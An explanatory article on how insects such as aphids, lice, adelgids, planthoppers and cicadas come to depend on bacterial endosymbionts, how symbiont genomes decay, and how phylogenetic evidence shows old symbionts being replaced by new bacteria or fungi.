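# Symbiont replacement in insects as evidence that obligate dependence can be escaped

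## How does an insect come to depend on a bacterium it cannot live without?

Many insects carry bacteria inside their own cells and cannot grow or breed normally without them. Biologists call a microbe that lives inside another organism an endosymbiont, or symbiont for short, and call the larger organism its host. Perhaps 15% of insects have such a close bacterial partner, according to estimates in *Unity Makes Strength*, a review by Gil and Latorre (2019). Some of these partnerships are more than a hundred million years old. Even so, several lineages of cicadas, aphids and weevils have lost such a bacterium and replaced it with another bacterium or a fungus. These symbiont replacements bear on whether an insect can escape a dependence that looks permanent, or only comes to depend on a different microbe. Judging them requires knowing what the old symbiont did for the insect and how the insect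 came to depend on it.

### Diets with something missing

Animals build their proteins from about twenty amino acids. They can make some of these themselves but must get the rest, called the essential amino acids, from food or from a symbiont. The same is true of most vitamins, which they need in much smaller amounts.

Aphids are small insects that feed on phloem sap, the fluid in which plants move sugar out of their leaves. Douglas and van Emden (2017), in *Nutrition and Symbiosis*, put its sucrose content at 0.5 to more than 1 mole per litre, or roughly 170 to more than 340 grams. Essential amino acids are scarce in it. *Host's demand for essential amino acids is compensated by an extracellular bacterial symbiont* compares sap from kudzu and soybean plants with the body protein of a stinkbug, another sap feeder. In the sap, 78 to 80% of the amino acids were non-essential, whereas essential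 ones made up 44.3% of the insect's protein. Cicadas have an even poorer diet because they drink xylem sap, the watery fluid that rises from the roots, which holds mostly minerals and very little sugar or organic nitrogen.

Grain has plenty of starch but few amino acids, lipids or vitamins. The rice weevil, a beetle that attacks stored cereals, gets five B vitamins and several amino acids from its bacterium, according to Kanyile, Engl and colleagues (2023) in *Endosymbiosis allows Sitophilus oryzae to persist in dry conditions*. One of those amino acids is tyrosine, which beetles need to harden and darken their cuticle, or outer shell. Insects lack the chemical pathway to make tyrosine from scratch.

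### Housing the bacteria and passing them on

The standard example is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives in nearly all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species and makes the essential amino acids that sap lacks. Aphids house it in bacteriocytes, specialised cells up to a tenth of a millimetre across. Douglas and van Emden report that the bacteria take up about 60% of the space outside the nucleus in each of these cells. The bacteriocytes often cluster above the gut and form an organ called the bacteriome.

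Aphids and their bacterium *Buchnera* make some amino acids together, and neither has the complete pathway. For leucine, isoleucine, valine and phenylalanine, *Buchnera* carries out the earlier steps and the aphid completes the final one.

An aphid gets its *Buchnera* only from its mother (vertical transmission). The bacteria leave bacteriocytes, the cells that house them, lying against the mother's ovary and enter the very young embryo or, in the generation that lays eggs, the unfertilised egg. *RNAi in the cereal weevil Sitophilus spp* describes how arriving bacteria prompt the weevil embryo to form bacteriocytes. According to *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015), aphid embryos set these cells aside before any *Buchnera* reach them, so forming them has become part of the insect's own development.

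Aphids have passed *Buchnera* from mother to offspring for so long that the family trees of the two match closely. The exact length of time is less certain. Bennett and Moran give 150 million years and Gil and Latorre about 200 million, while Manzano-Marín, Szabó and colleagues, in *Happens in the best of subfamilies*, say only that the transfer began at least 80 to 150 million years ago.

### How the bacterium's genome decays

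*Buchnera* belongs to the same broad group as *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, but *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles* reports that the *Buchnera* chromosome is only about 11% as long. The strain in the pea aphid has 610,000 base pairs, or letters, of DNA, while the strain in the cedar aphid has 402,000, with just 362 genes for proteins. Several features of life inside an insect drive this progressive loss of DNA, which biologists call genome erosion.

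Relaxed selection is one reason symbionts lose genes. Natural selection keeps a gene working only while bacteria with a broken copy leave fewer descendants. Inside a bacteriocyte, the host provides shelter and many ready-made compounds, so a bacterium can lose the genes for coping with the outside world without harm. It can also lose genes that the insect may later need. In some aphids that live in galls, the swellings they cause on plants, *Buchnera* has lost the pathways for making certain nutrients. Bennett and Moran think this is probably because galls enrich the sap. Such an aphid lineage may be unable to go back to ordinary sap.

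Harmful mutations can also spread by chance, especially in a small population. About 1,800 *Buchnera* cells pass through the egg to each new aphid generation, but the population that matters genetically may be much smaller. *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis* (Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that tracked *Buchnera* variants from one aphid generation to the next. The variants' proportions changed about as much as one would expect if only 10 to 20 genomes were passed on.

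The fewer bacteria a mother passes on, the more likely it is that all of them carry harmful mutations. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of her bacteria still has a genome free of such mutations. If 1,800 bacteria, drawn independently at random, founded the next generation, the chance that all of them had damaged genomes would be 0.9^1,800, which is effectively zero. With 15 bacteria, the chance would be 0.9^15, or about 21%.

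Free-living bacteria can sometimes recover from such an accident, because two cells with different defects can exchange DNA and leave a descendant with neither. *Buchnera* cannot, because it reproduces by plain copying within one maternal line and takes in no genes from elsewhere. When the undamaged genomes have gone, the best that remain carry one harmful mutation. Eventually chance removes those too, and the best then carry two. This irreversible build-up is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Once mutations have disabled a gene, its DNA tends to disappear, because deletions outnumber insertions in bacteria. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes this as one of the most widely accepted explanations of small genomes, though it adds that the mechanisms are far from established.

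The clam studied by Mirchandani and colleagues provides a rough check on the role of outside genes. From rare variants in a single animal, they estimated that about eight symbiont genomes, with a margin of 1 to 17, start each new generation, a bottleneck at least as tight as the one in aphids. Yet after an estimated 70 to 80 million years, the clam's symbiont still has about 1.2 million letters of DNA, roughly twice as many as *Buchnera* has in the pea aphid. They attribute this to clam symbionts occasionally moving between hosts and exchanging DNA. One clam is weak evidence, and clams differ from aphids in many other ways, but a narrow bottleneck alone does not seem to be enough to shrink a genome as much as *Buchnera*'s.

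*Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* identifies selection as the limit on the ratchet. An aphid whose *Buchnera* make too few amino acids has fewer young, so fewer of her defective bacteria are passed on. Consistent with this, most *Buchnera* strains have kept most of their genes for making essential amino acids but lost many others.

The insect changes as well. A mutation that would harm an aphid without *Buchnera* may be harmless while the bacterium is present, so it can persist and spread. Other aphid mutations spread because they make up for something the bacterium has lost, which allows the bacterium to lose still more. Bennett and Moran call this process a "rabbit hole", easy to enter and generally impossible to leave. Eroded *Buchnera* proteins also tolerate heat poorly, which may restrict where aphids can live, according to *Extended genomes*. Some biologists see erosion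 as a cause of symbiont replacement.

### Taking *Buchnera* away

Researchers find out what a symbiont does mainly by killing it and watching the host. In *Effects of Endosymbiont Disruption on the Nutritional Dynamics of the Pea Aphid*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2018) let newborn pea aphids feed for two days on bean plants whose roots stood in an antibiotic solution, then moved them to untreated plants. Only two of the six antibiotics had reduced *Buchnera* to below detection by day 11. Aphids given one of these, rifampicin, weighed on average 1.24 milligrams that day, compared with 3.53 for healthy aphids. The treated aphids were about half the normal length and produced no young. On day 8, healthy aphids contained about three times as much protein as the treated ones.

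Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the drug itself could cause some of the shortfall. But Douglas and van Emden, reviewing older experiments, describe the same outcome at doses that have no apparent direct effect on the insect. Adults stop reproducing within a day or two of treatment. Aphids treated at birth grow slowly and stay very small, and any offspring they have are stillborn or soon die. *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis of the aphid alarm pheromone* reports that two other species, the peach–potato aphid and the cotton aphid, also lost all ability to reproduce, though the treatment significantly changed lifespan only in the cotton aphid. An aphid without *Buchnera* can therefore live for some time, but it cannot leave descendants.

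### What "obligate" can mean

Biologists call a symbiont obligate when the host cannot grow or reproduce normally without it in its natural setting, and facultative when the host can do without it. Pea aphids, for instance, often carry facultative bacteria that help them survive heat or parasitic wasps, but many individuals have none. Definitions of "obligate" vary, however. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, requires that separation kill both partners. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, require only that one partner be unable to live alone. The word therefore covers three kinds of need, and an insect that changes symbionts may escape one but keep another.

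The host may need a function the bacterium performs rather than that particular bacterium. An aphid feeding on plant sap needs a source of essential amino acids, and in principle any source would do, including another bacterium or a richer food.

The host may instead need one particular partner, even when the original service is available elsewhere. Sullivan recounts an experiment in which bacteria killed most of a laboratory population of amoebae. The few survivors kept the bacteria in their cells and soon could not live without them. The infection had suppressed the amoebae's own production of an enzyme, so they relied on the bacteria for it. Nothing suggests that the amoebae had gained anything. Sullivan calls this addictive symbiosis and sees it in insects too. When researchers removed the symbionts of a leafhopper, a relative of the cicadas, its embryos developed without abdominal segments.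 Embryos that kept some of the symbionts were missing only some of the segments. Insects were surely forming segments before this symbiont arrived, so Sullivan infers that leafhopper development adjusted to the bacteria's presence and now goes wrong without them. Nobody can examine the leafhopper's ancestors to confirm this, but the amoebae show that the process can happen quickly.

Specialists disagree about whether an aphid needs *Buchnera* itself or only its amino acids. Bennett and Moran report that females without *Buchnera* have few or no young even on a diet with enough nutrients, and conclude that the need has spread beyond nutrition into development. Douglas and van Emden find no specific defect in the embryos of such aphids and call the role of *Buchnera* "predominantly, and probably exclusively, nutritional". Feeding experiments cannot easily settle the question, because nutrients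 in the mother's food may not reach her embryos in the right amounts. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* (Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu, 2003) provides more telling evidence. It reports that pea aphids that had lost *Buchnera* entirely could survive and reproduce when they carried a certain facultative bacterium, which moved into the vacant bacteriocytes. Another bacterium can therefore replace *Buchnera*, at least imperfectly, but the aphid may still need some bacterium in those cells and not just amino acids.

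Lastly, the symbiont may need the host. *Buchnera* cannot multiply outside an aphid. This dependence can develop early. The rice weevil's bacterium has lived in weevils for only about 30,000 years, and *The transposable element-rich genome of the cereal pest Sitophilus oryzae* reports that it already relies on the insect for several amino acids and nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. We can infer little from the bacterium's dependence about how badly the weevil needs it.

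### Why a laboratory result may not hold in the wild

Researchers can rear rice weevils without any symbiont, and on that evidence alone the bacterium would count as facultative. Yet every natural population carries it, and *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally?* treats this as a test of obligacy alongside the effects of removal. Kanyile and colleagues tested whether humidity could explain why the bacterium is always present. They put groups of 30 weevils, with or without symbionts, on 30 grams of wheat at 60% or 47% relative humidity and counted the beetles after three months. In the drier air, the weevils with symbionts multiplied more than 33-fold, while those without did not increase. In the moister air, lacking the symbiont did much less harm.

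The symbiont-free beetles were smaller and lost water faster, which fits the symbiont's role in building the cuticle. There were only two groups for each condition, so the figure of 33 is rough, but the contrast is large. People keep grain stores dry to prevent mould, so the humid incubator had masked a need that the beetles would have in their usual home. The same caution applies to the sawtoothed grain beetle. *A Novel, Extremely Elongated, and Endocellular Bacterial Symbiont Supports Cuticle Formation* reports that a line of these beetles grew and reproduced normally for over 20 months without their symbiont, but later work linked its absence to a thinner cuticle and greater risk from drought and predators.

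Removal experiments can therefore overstate an insect's dependence on its symbiont if the antibiotic harms the insect directly, or understate it if laboratory conditions are easier than those in the wild.

### Replacement, complementation and loss

An insect's food might lack two nutrients, P and Q, both of which its old symbiont, bacterium A, makes. A second bacterium, B, might then enter the insect and pass from mother to offspring.

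Suppose an insect depends on bacterium A for two nutrients, P and Q, and then acquires bacterium B. If A's gene for making Q decays, B can make Q, and both bacteria stay, the insect now needs both. This is symbiont complementation, and biologists call the pair co-obligate. Many cicadas have such a pair, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*. If B can make both P and Q and A disappears, the event is symbiont replacement, and the insect still needs a supplier of P and Q. If A disappears and nothing takes over its role, the event is symbiont loss, and the lineage survives only if it can find P and Q in its food or make them itself.

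Complementation is common in aphids. Kucuk, Trendle and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Mercenaries*, count at least six independent origins of co-obligate partnerships and think that more than 10% of aphid species may have one. Complementation is also easy to mistake for a replacement in progress. The cedar aphid carries a very eroded *Buchnera* and a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, and needs both to make the amino acid tryptophan. Researchers had proposed that the healthier *Serratia* was taking over, until they sequenced its genome. As Gil and Latorre explain, *Buchnera* in this aphid can make only anthranilate, an early intermediate on the way to tryptophan, while *Serratia* has the genes to turn anthranilate into tryptophan but has lost the genes for making anthranilate. The aphid and both bacteria depend on the resulting tryptophan, which *Serratia* could not supply without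 *Buchnera*.

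## How can anyone tell that a symbiont was replaced, and how often has it happened?

Most symbiont replacements happened thousands or millions of years ago, so biologists have to infer them from the DNA of living insects and their microbes. They mainly compare the insects' family tree with that of the microbes.

### Matching and mismatching trees

Biologists build such a tree by reading the same gene in many species and grouping the species whose copies share mutations. Each fork represents one lineage splitting into two, and the length of a branch usually represents the number of mutations along it. For bacteria, they usually use the 16S rRNA gene, which every bacterium has because it encodes part of the machinery for making proteins.

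When a symbiont passes only from mother to offspring, its lineage splits whenever its host splits into new species, which biologists call cospeciation. If insect species 1 and 2 are close relatives and species 3 is more distantly related, their symbionts should be related in the same way. The evolutionary trees of aphids and *Buchnera* match like this, and *Independent and repeated acquisition of Sodalis endosymbiotic bacteria* (Soto-Patiño, Walden and colleagues, 2025) lists similar matches in whiteflies, bat flies and several other groups. If instead species 1 and 3 have related bacteria, but species 2 has one whose nearest relatives live in rotting wood, the simplest explanation is that a new bacterium replaced the old one somewhere on the branch leading to species 2.

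That conclusion is safe only if the old symbiont has gone. Laboratories often look for symbionts by copying their 16S genes, which works better on some bacteria than on others. Šochová, Husník and colleagues (2017) point out in *Arsenophonus and Sodalis replacements shape evolution of symbiosis in louse flies* that facultative bacteria tend to have several copies of the gene, while long-standing obligate symbionts have fewer, often with mutations where the copying has to start. A test can therefore detect a passing infection and miss the obligate symbiont beside it. To guard against this, researchers also stain the insect's tissues with fluorescent probes that stick to one kind of bacterium. They check whether the newcomer lives in the bacteriocytes, reaches the eggs and is present in every population.

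The trees also help to trace a new symbiont's origin. If it came from another insect, it groups with that insect's symbiont at the end of a long branch, because the two share part of their history. If it was recently a free-living bacterium, its branch starts close to that bacterium's.

### Counting events, not species

If one insect lineage replaces its symbiont and then splits into fifty species, all fifty carry the new microbe, but only one replacement has happened. Biologists therefore place the changes on the insects' evolutionary tree and look for the history with the fewest changes, a principle called parsimony.

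Adelgids, small relatives of aphids that feed on conifers, are a good example. Each species has two obligate symbionts, one older and one younger. Von Dohlen, Spaulding and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae*, compared the five main lineages, each of which feeds on a different conifer for part of its life cycle. The pine lineage branched off first, followed by hemlock and then fir, and the Douglas-fir and larch lineages split from each other last. The older symbiont is *Annandia* in the pine and hemlock adelgids, a relative of *Serratia* in the fir and Douglas-fir adelgids, and *Vallotia* in the larch adelgids.

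If the common ancestor had *Annandia*, two replacements are enough. The *Serratia* relative would have replaced *Annandia* after the hemlock lineage branched off. It would later have disappeared from the ancestor of the larch adelgids, leaving *Vallotia*, previously the younger partner, as the older one. If the common ancestor had the *Serratia* relative, *Annandia* would have had to take over separately in the pine and hemlock lineages, for a total of three replacements including the one in the larch lineage. Von Dohlen and colleagues adopt the history with two replacements and add five separate arrivals of younger symbionts.

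Counting the species that have a new symbiont can overstate how many times replacement happened. In a Costa Rican rainforest, Siehl, Vyhnal and Goffredi (2024), in *Friendly fungi*, found 15 species of planthoppers (sap-feeding insects related to cicadas) that had a yeast-like symbiont and none of the usual symbiotic bacteria. The fungi form only two groups on the fungal tree, so as few as two arrivals might account for all 15 species.

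Planthoppers lost their original bacteria more times than that. These bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, pass only from mother to offspring, so a lineage that has lost them cannot get them back. In two of the families concerned, the temperate species examined so far have bacteria and no fungus. The bacteria must therefore have been lost separately within each of those families, and again in a third, the Flatidae, where every species examined has only fungi. That makes at least three replacements, if each family is a single branch of the tree. A fungus may have lived beside the bacteria for a long time before they were lost, as one does today in two other species from the same forest.

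### Signs of a recent arrival

A symbiont's genome erodes over time, so how eroded it is gives a rough idea of how long the bacterium has lived in insects. The genus *Sodalis* has both free-living and symbiotic members. The genome of the free-living *Sodalis praecaptivus* has 5.16 million letters, while those of *Sodalis* symbionts in mealybugs, another group of sap feeders, have between 0.35 and 3.7 million. *Retention of an Endosymbiont for the Production of a Single Molecule* notes that the symbionts with larger genomes are usually interpreted as the newer ones.

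Recent symbionts also carry many broken genes that deletions have not yet removed.

Symbionts also lose enzymes that repair damaged G, which is partly why the letters A and T become more common in their DNA and G and C become rarer. Among the adelgid symbionts, G and C make up about 45% of the 16S gene in *Annandia*, compared with 55% in a free-living relative. In *Vallotia*, which arrived later, they make up 53%, also compared with 55%.

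Mutations accumulate faster in bacteria living inside insects than in those living outside, so a short branch on the tree suggests that a symbiont arrived recently. The ability to grow without an insect may also indicate a recent arrival. Several strains of *Sodalis* and of *Arsenophonus*, another common insect symbiont, grow in laboratory dishes, which *Buchnera* cannot do.

None of these signs dates a replacement precisely. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared branch length with age in louse symbionts that had split along with their hosts, using the louse tree to date them. Age explained only 18% of the variation in branch length, which was not statistically significant. The number of surviving genes for copying and repairing DNA explained 79%. A symbiont that loses its repair genes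 early will therefore look older than it is.

### The feather lice of pigeons and doves

Lice of the genus *Columbicola* spend their whole lives on pigeons and doves and eat mainly feathers. The genes their symbionts have kept suggest that the bacteria supply B vitamins, which feathers lack. In *Phylogenetic analysis of symbionts in feather-feeding lice of the genus Columbicola*, Smith, Oakeson and colleagues (2013) sequenced symbionts from more than 40 members of the genus, collected around the world. Each had a single symbiont. In the species examined under the microscope, the bacteria lived in bacteriocytes and passed into the eggs, so one would expect the symbionts' evolutionary tree to match that of the lice.

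The symbionts fell into three separate groups of bacteria, which Smith and colleagues labelled A, B and C. Using the 16S gene, they found 17 forks that might represent cospeciation. Using three genes and fewer species, they found six. They then shuffled the symbiont tree 10,000 times and found that neither number was higher than expected by chance.

Group A, the largest, includes *S. praecaptivus*. This part of the tree looks like a comb, with very short gaps between the forks and a long branch for almost every symbiont. Statistical support for the order of the forks was poor. Too little data could have explained this, so Smith and colleagues simulated the tree that repeated arrivals would produce. In the simulation, the 16S gene of *S. praecaptivus* mutated slowly for 5,000 rounds while copies split off at various times, each mutating eight times as fast.

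The simulated sequences gave the same comb-shaped tree, with the same poor support. The slowly evolving ancestor picks up hardly any mutations between one symbiont lineage splitting off and the next, so its descendants share almost no mutations that would show the order in which they split off. When one simulated symbiont split in two halfway through, as it would in cospeciation, the tree recovered the pair with 100% support. If the lice and their symbionts had a long history of cospeciation, the real tree should therefore have shown it.

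Separate arrivals count as replacements only if the lice already had symbionts. Smith and colleagues think they probably did. Symbionts from groups A and B live in the same kind of cells and take the same route into the egg. The 16S genes of the group B and C symbionts they tested had also changed about 1.4 times as fast as those of free-living relatives, compared with 1.2 times for group A, which suggests that B and C have been in lice for longer. This evidence is indirect, but if no symbiont had replaced another, it would be hard to explain why so many lice each have exactly one, in the same place.

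Smith and colleagues give no total number of replacements. Boyd and colleagues later analysed DNA from 61 samples of *Columbicola* lice and identified 34 *Sodalis* lineages whose genomes are decaying independently. Some of these lineages descend from a single symbiont that diverged along with its hosts, but most of the lice seem to have acquired their *Sodalis* separately. That implies roughly two or three dozen acquisitions in one genus, nearly all of them replacements if the common ancestor had a symbiont.

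The dates are less certain. Smith and colleagues used a mutation rate from a weevil symbiont to estimate that the group A symbionts separated from *S. praecaptivus* between 54,000 and 367,000 years ago. But Boyd and colleagues found pairs of *Sodalis* that diverged alongside their hosts at least 1.7 million years ago, so the symbionts must already have been living in those lice. Smith and colleagues' estimate must therefore be too recent for some of the lice. Even so, these symbionts are much younger than the genus *Columbicola*, which began to diversify at least 15 million years ago.

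Soto-Patiño and colleagues extended the search to 1,020 feather-louse genomes and found *Sodalis* in 228 of them, spread over 57 genera. Their analysis also shows a weakness of automated parsimony. In the program they used, the user sets a penalty for each kind of event, and the program finds the history with the lowest total penalty. It cannot represent the uptake of a bacterium from outside, so it has to explain mismatches as jumps between lice or as old splits followed by losses, and its totals are therefore not counts of replacements. With a penalty of 2 for a jump and 1 for a loss, the best history had 154 jumps and 9 losses. When they raised the jump penalty to 15, because lice on different birds seldom meet, the best history had 11 jumps and 1,113 losses.

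### Other insects

Louse flies, which suck the blood of birds and mammals, have at least five obligate symbiont lineages of separate origin, four of *Arsenophonus* and one of *Sodalis*. Nobody knows what their common ancestor carried. If it had one of these five, the other four are replacements. The genus *Crataerina* is a clearer case, because its relatives still have an older *Arsenophonus* while it has a newer one that is still losing genes.

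In mealybugs, the symbiont that gets replaced lives inside another bacterium, *Tremblaya*. *Tremblaya* dates back to the common ancestor of all mealybugs, but the bacteria inside it come from several lineages and arrived at different times.

The largest genomic survey of planthoppers is *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* by Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026). It found *Vidania*, usually together with *Sulcia*, in 87 of 149 species, or 58%. Every species that lacked both had a fungus from the Hypocreales, a group that includes many fungi that kill insects. An earlier survey of a different set of species, *Variable organization of symbiont-containing tissue across planthoppers hosting different heritable endosymbionts*, found *Vidania* in 77%, so such percentages depend heavily on which species people collect. It concludes that planthoppers have lost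 one or both bacteria many times, but doesn't give an exact number.

| Group | Old partner | New partner | Minimum number of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louse flies (Šochová and colleagues) | An older *Arsenophonus* in *Crataerina*; otherwise unknown | Other *Arsenophonus* strains; *Sodalis* | 1, or 5 if the common ancestor had one of today's five lineages |
| Adelgids (von Dohlen and colleagues) | *Annandia*, then a *Serratia* relative | The *Serratia* relative, then *Vallotia* | 2, counting only the older partner |
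| Mealybugs (*Retention of an Endosymbiont*) | Earlier bacteria living inside *Tremblaya* | Other bacteria, often *Sodalis* | 2; "multiple times", with no exact count |
| Planthoppers (Siehl and colleagues) | *Sulcia* and *Vidania* | Hypocreales fungi | 3, from the families in the Costa Rican survey |

These are minimum figures because a second replacement on the same branch erases the traces of the first. No one has a total for all insects, and the pace varies widely. Many planthoppers have kept *Vidania* for about 263 million years, while *Columbicola* lice seem to have changed symbionts dozens of times in far less time. Von Dohlen and colleagues think that sap feeders usually keep their oldest symbiont and replace the younger ones, which makes the adelgids unusual.

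### What the trees leave open

A phylogenetic tree can show that a symbiont changed without showing why. In adelgids, many changes fall on the same branches as moves to new conifers, and von Dohlen and colleagues suggest that shifts in diet weakened the insects' need for their old symbionts. But a branch can cover millions of years, so two events on it need not be connected. Diet is an unlikely explanation for symbiont changes in *Columbicola*, since all these lice eat much the same food. When researchers moved lice between species of pigeons and doves, they could still feed and reproduce.

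Trees also don't show the order of gain and loss within a branch. The old symbiont may have died out before the newcomer arrived, or the newcomer may have moved in beside it and made it redundant. An insect that carries both microbes may be halfway through a replacement, or it may have a stable co-obligate pair, as the cedar aphid does. Michalik and colleagues say that working out the order would require dense sampling of closely related species. Even that would miss insects that lost a symbiont and died out, because they left no DNA to put on the tree.

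## What happened in cicadas?

Cicadas are sap-feeding insects whose young live underground for years and suck xylem sap from roots. Every cicada that biologists have examined carries the bacterium *Sulcia*. Many also carry a second bacterium, *Hodgkinia*. In other species a fungus has replaced *Hodgkinia*, and in some of those a second fungus has since replaced the first.

### Two bacteria, ten amino acids

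Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* that *Sulcia*, often called *Karelsulcia* in recent papers, has genes for making eight of the ten essential amino acids. *Hodgkinia* makes the other two, histidine and methionine, and the vitamins cobalamin (B12) and riboflavin (B2). Xylem sap contains too little of these nutrients, so a cicada with this pair of bacteria needs both.

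The two genomes are among the smallest known. *Sulcia* has fewer than 300,000 letters of DNA, less than half as many as *Buchnera* in the pea aphid, and *Hodgkinia* typically has fewer than 150,000. Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, trace *Sulcia* back as far as 260 million years, to the common ancestor of cicadas, leafhoppers, planthoppers and their relatives. *Hodgkinia* lives only in cicadas, so it must be younger.

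*Hodgkinia* itself seems to have replaced an earlier symbiont. *Phylogeny, biogeography and ecological diversification of the Oriental cicadas* (2025), a project record from Northwest A&F University in China, dates the start of the partnership with *Sulcia* to about 340 million years ago. *Sulcia*'s companion at that time belonged to a different class of bacteria from *Hodgkinia*, which replaced it in the common ancestor of all cicadas.

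Related insects have also changed *Sulcia*'s companion many times. Bell-Roberts, Douglas and Werner (2019), in *Match and mismatch between dietary switches and microbial partners*, counted 14 or 15 losses of the original companion across the wider group, nine of which involved a switch to a different bacterium. These switches were not associated with changes in diet. But *Sulcia* itself is probably necessary for feeding on xylem, which would help explain why cicadas have kept it.

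### How *Hodgkinia* breaks up

In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, each with only part of the original set of genes. For example, a cicada's *Hodgkinia* cells might all start with a gene for making histidine and a gene for making methionine. If one mutation destroys the histidine gene in one cell and another destroys the methionine gene in a second cell, neither does much harm at first, because the insect draws on thousands of other *Hodgkinia* cells. By chance, the descendants of the two damaged cells may become common and the intact cells die out. The cicada then needs both damaged lineages, and each can go on losing genes that the other still has. The result resembles symbiont complementation, except that both partners descend from the same bacterium.

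Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, describe how far *Hodgkinia* has split in different cicadas. One species in the American genus *Diceroprocta* has a single *Hodgkinia* lineage. Species in the South American genus *Tettigades* have between one and six, and the splits happened within about the last 4 million years. The periodical cicadas of North America (*Magicicada*), which spend 13 or 17 years underground, may have dozens.

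Splitting makes it harder for a mother to give each egg everything it needs. *Tettigades chilensis* has six *Hodgkinia* lineages. The rarest makes up about 0.8% of the *Hodgkinia* cells and is the only one with a particular gene for making cobalamin. If cells enter an egg at random, the chance that an egg receiving *n* cells gets none of that lineage is 0.992^*n*, which is about 45% for 100 cells, 2% for 500 and practically zero for 10,000. One cell may also be too few to start a healthy population. In simulations by Campbell and colleagues, an egg of this species needed more than 500 *Hodgkinia* cells if one cell of each lineage was enough, and more than 8,000 if it needed 50 of each. A periodical cicada with about 30 lineages needed four to five times as many.

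They then estimated the actual numbers from microscope images of newly laid eggs. *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has one *Hodgkinia* lineage, put about 4,900 *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg. *T. chilensis* put in about 12,000, and the periodical cicada *Magicicada septendecim* about 30,000. They had only five or six counts per species, and the increase over the single-lineage species was significant for the periodical cicada but not for *T. chilensis*. The number of *Sulcia* cells varied much less, from about 2,600 to 5,600, and was lowest in the periodical cicada. The increase therefore seems to be a response to the splitting of *Hodgkinia* rather than a general change in how cicadas supply their eggs.

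The response appears to work. Every *Tettigades* egg that Campbell and colleagues tested contained all the *Hodgkinia* lineages. In the periodical cicada they could follow only two variants of one gene, so they might have missed the loss of a rare lineage.

A cicada lays roughly 400 to 600 eggs. For 500 eggs, a periodical cicada has to supply about 15 million *Hodgkinia* cells, compared with about 2.5 million for *T. ulnaria*. The mother must feed and house the extra bacteria, or produce them quickly while she is laying, and they may crowd out *Sulcia*. Campbell and colleagues regard this as one of the main disadvantages of splitting, but they inferred it from cell counts and did not measure whether such cicadas leave fewer young.

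They also speculate that the remedy makes the problem worse, because a larger *Hodgkinia* population offers more chances for new mutations, and so for more splitting, which would require still more cells. But this cycle is not inevitable, since *Diceroprocta semicincta* and *T. ulnaria* diverged tens of millions of years ago and both still have an unsplit *Hodgkinia*.

The cicadas' many years as nymphs may partly explain why splitting goes so far. According to National Geographic, nymphs barely grow for most of their years underground and need little from their symbionts, so damaged bacteria can multiply without harming the insect. In a short-lived aphid, selection would soon remove both the damaged bacteria and their host. The biologist John McCutcheon, who worked on the egg counts, told the magazine that the split was a "very clear case of non-adaptive evolution", because neither *Hodgkinia*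 nor the cicada benefited.

### A missing bacterium in Japan

Early genetic work on cicadas in the Americas and Australia had found *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia* together, so biologists had reason to expect the same pair elsewhere. Matsuura and colleagues collected 219 cicadas from 73 populations in Japan, representing 24 of the country's 35 known species. They searched for bacteria by copying the 16S gene, and for 20 of the species they also sequenced all the DNA in the bacteriomes.

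All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced *Hodgkinia* from six of those nine and could not assemble a complete genome from any of them. Five of the six had at least two versions of its 16S gene, a sign that *Hodgkinia* is splitting in Japan too. *Sulcia* had a complete genome of the usual size in all 20 species in which they sequenced it, and its family tree closely matched that of the cicadas.

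The other 15 species still needed a source of histidine and methionine. Matsuura and colleagues dissected them and saw many budding cells that looked like yeast. The cells' DNA was most similar to that of *Ophiocordyceps*, a genus of fungi that infect and kill insects. Fluorescent probes showed the fungus in the insects' tissues and in developing eggs, where it was packed into a ball with *Sulcia*, so mothers evidently pass it to their young. All 15 species had such a fungus, and no individual had both a fungus and *Hodgkinia*.

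The cicada species with fungi do not form a single branch on the cicadas' evolutionary tree. The simplest history that fits is that fungi replaced *Hodgkinia* three separate times.

The fungi's evolutionary tree suggests further changes. If one ancestral cicada had acquired a fungus and passed it down, the fungal tree would match the cicada tree, and the insect-killing species would fall outside the group of symbionts. The trees match in places, as with the two species of *Graptopsaltria*, whose closely related fungi suggest that their common ancestor already had one. But the trees as a whole do not match, and several fungi that kill cicadas, such as *Ophiocordyceps longissima*, sit among the symbionts. Matsuura and colleagues conclude that new fungi replaced older fungal symbionts at least three times.

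Some symbiotic fungi may instead have gone back to killing insects, which would also place insect-killing fungi among the symbionts in the evolutionary tree. Matsuura and colleagues consider this less likely but cannot rule it out. However, it would not explain why the branching order of the symbiotic fungi differs from that of their hosts.

### A symbiont that grows in a dish

One fungus may have arrived quite recently. Matsuura and colleagues tried to grow the symbionts of 53 cicadas from six species on ordinary nutrient plates, but only the fungus from *Meimuna opalifera* grew. Its strains from three places in Japan were almost identical. Small colonies took more than a month to form at 25°C and later thickened into hard lumps, similar to the hard mass that *Ophiocordyceps* fungi form inside the insects they kill.

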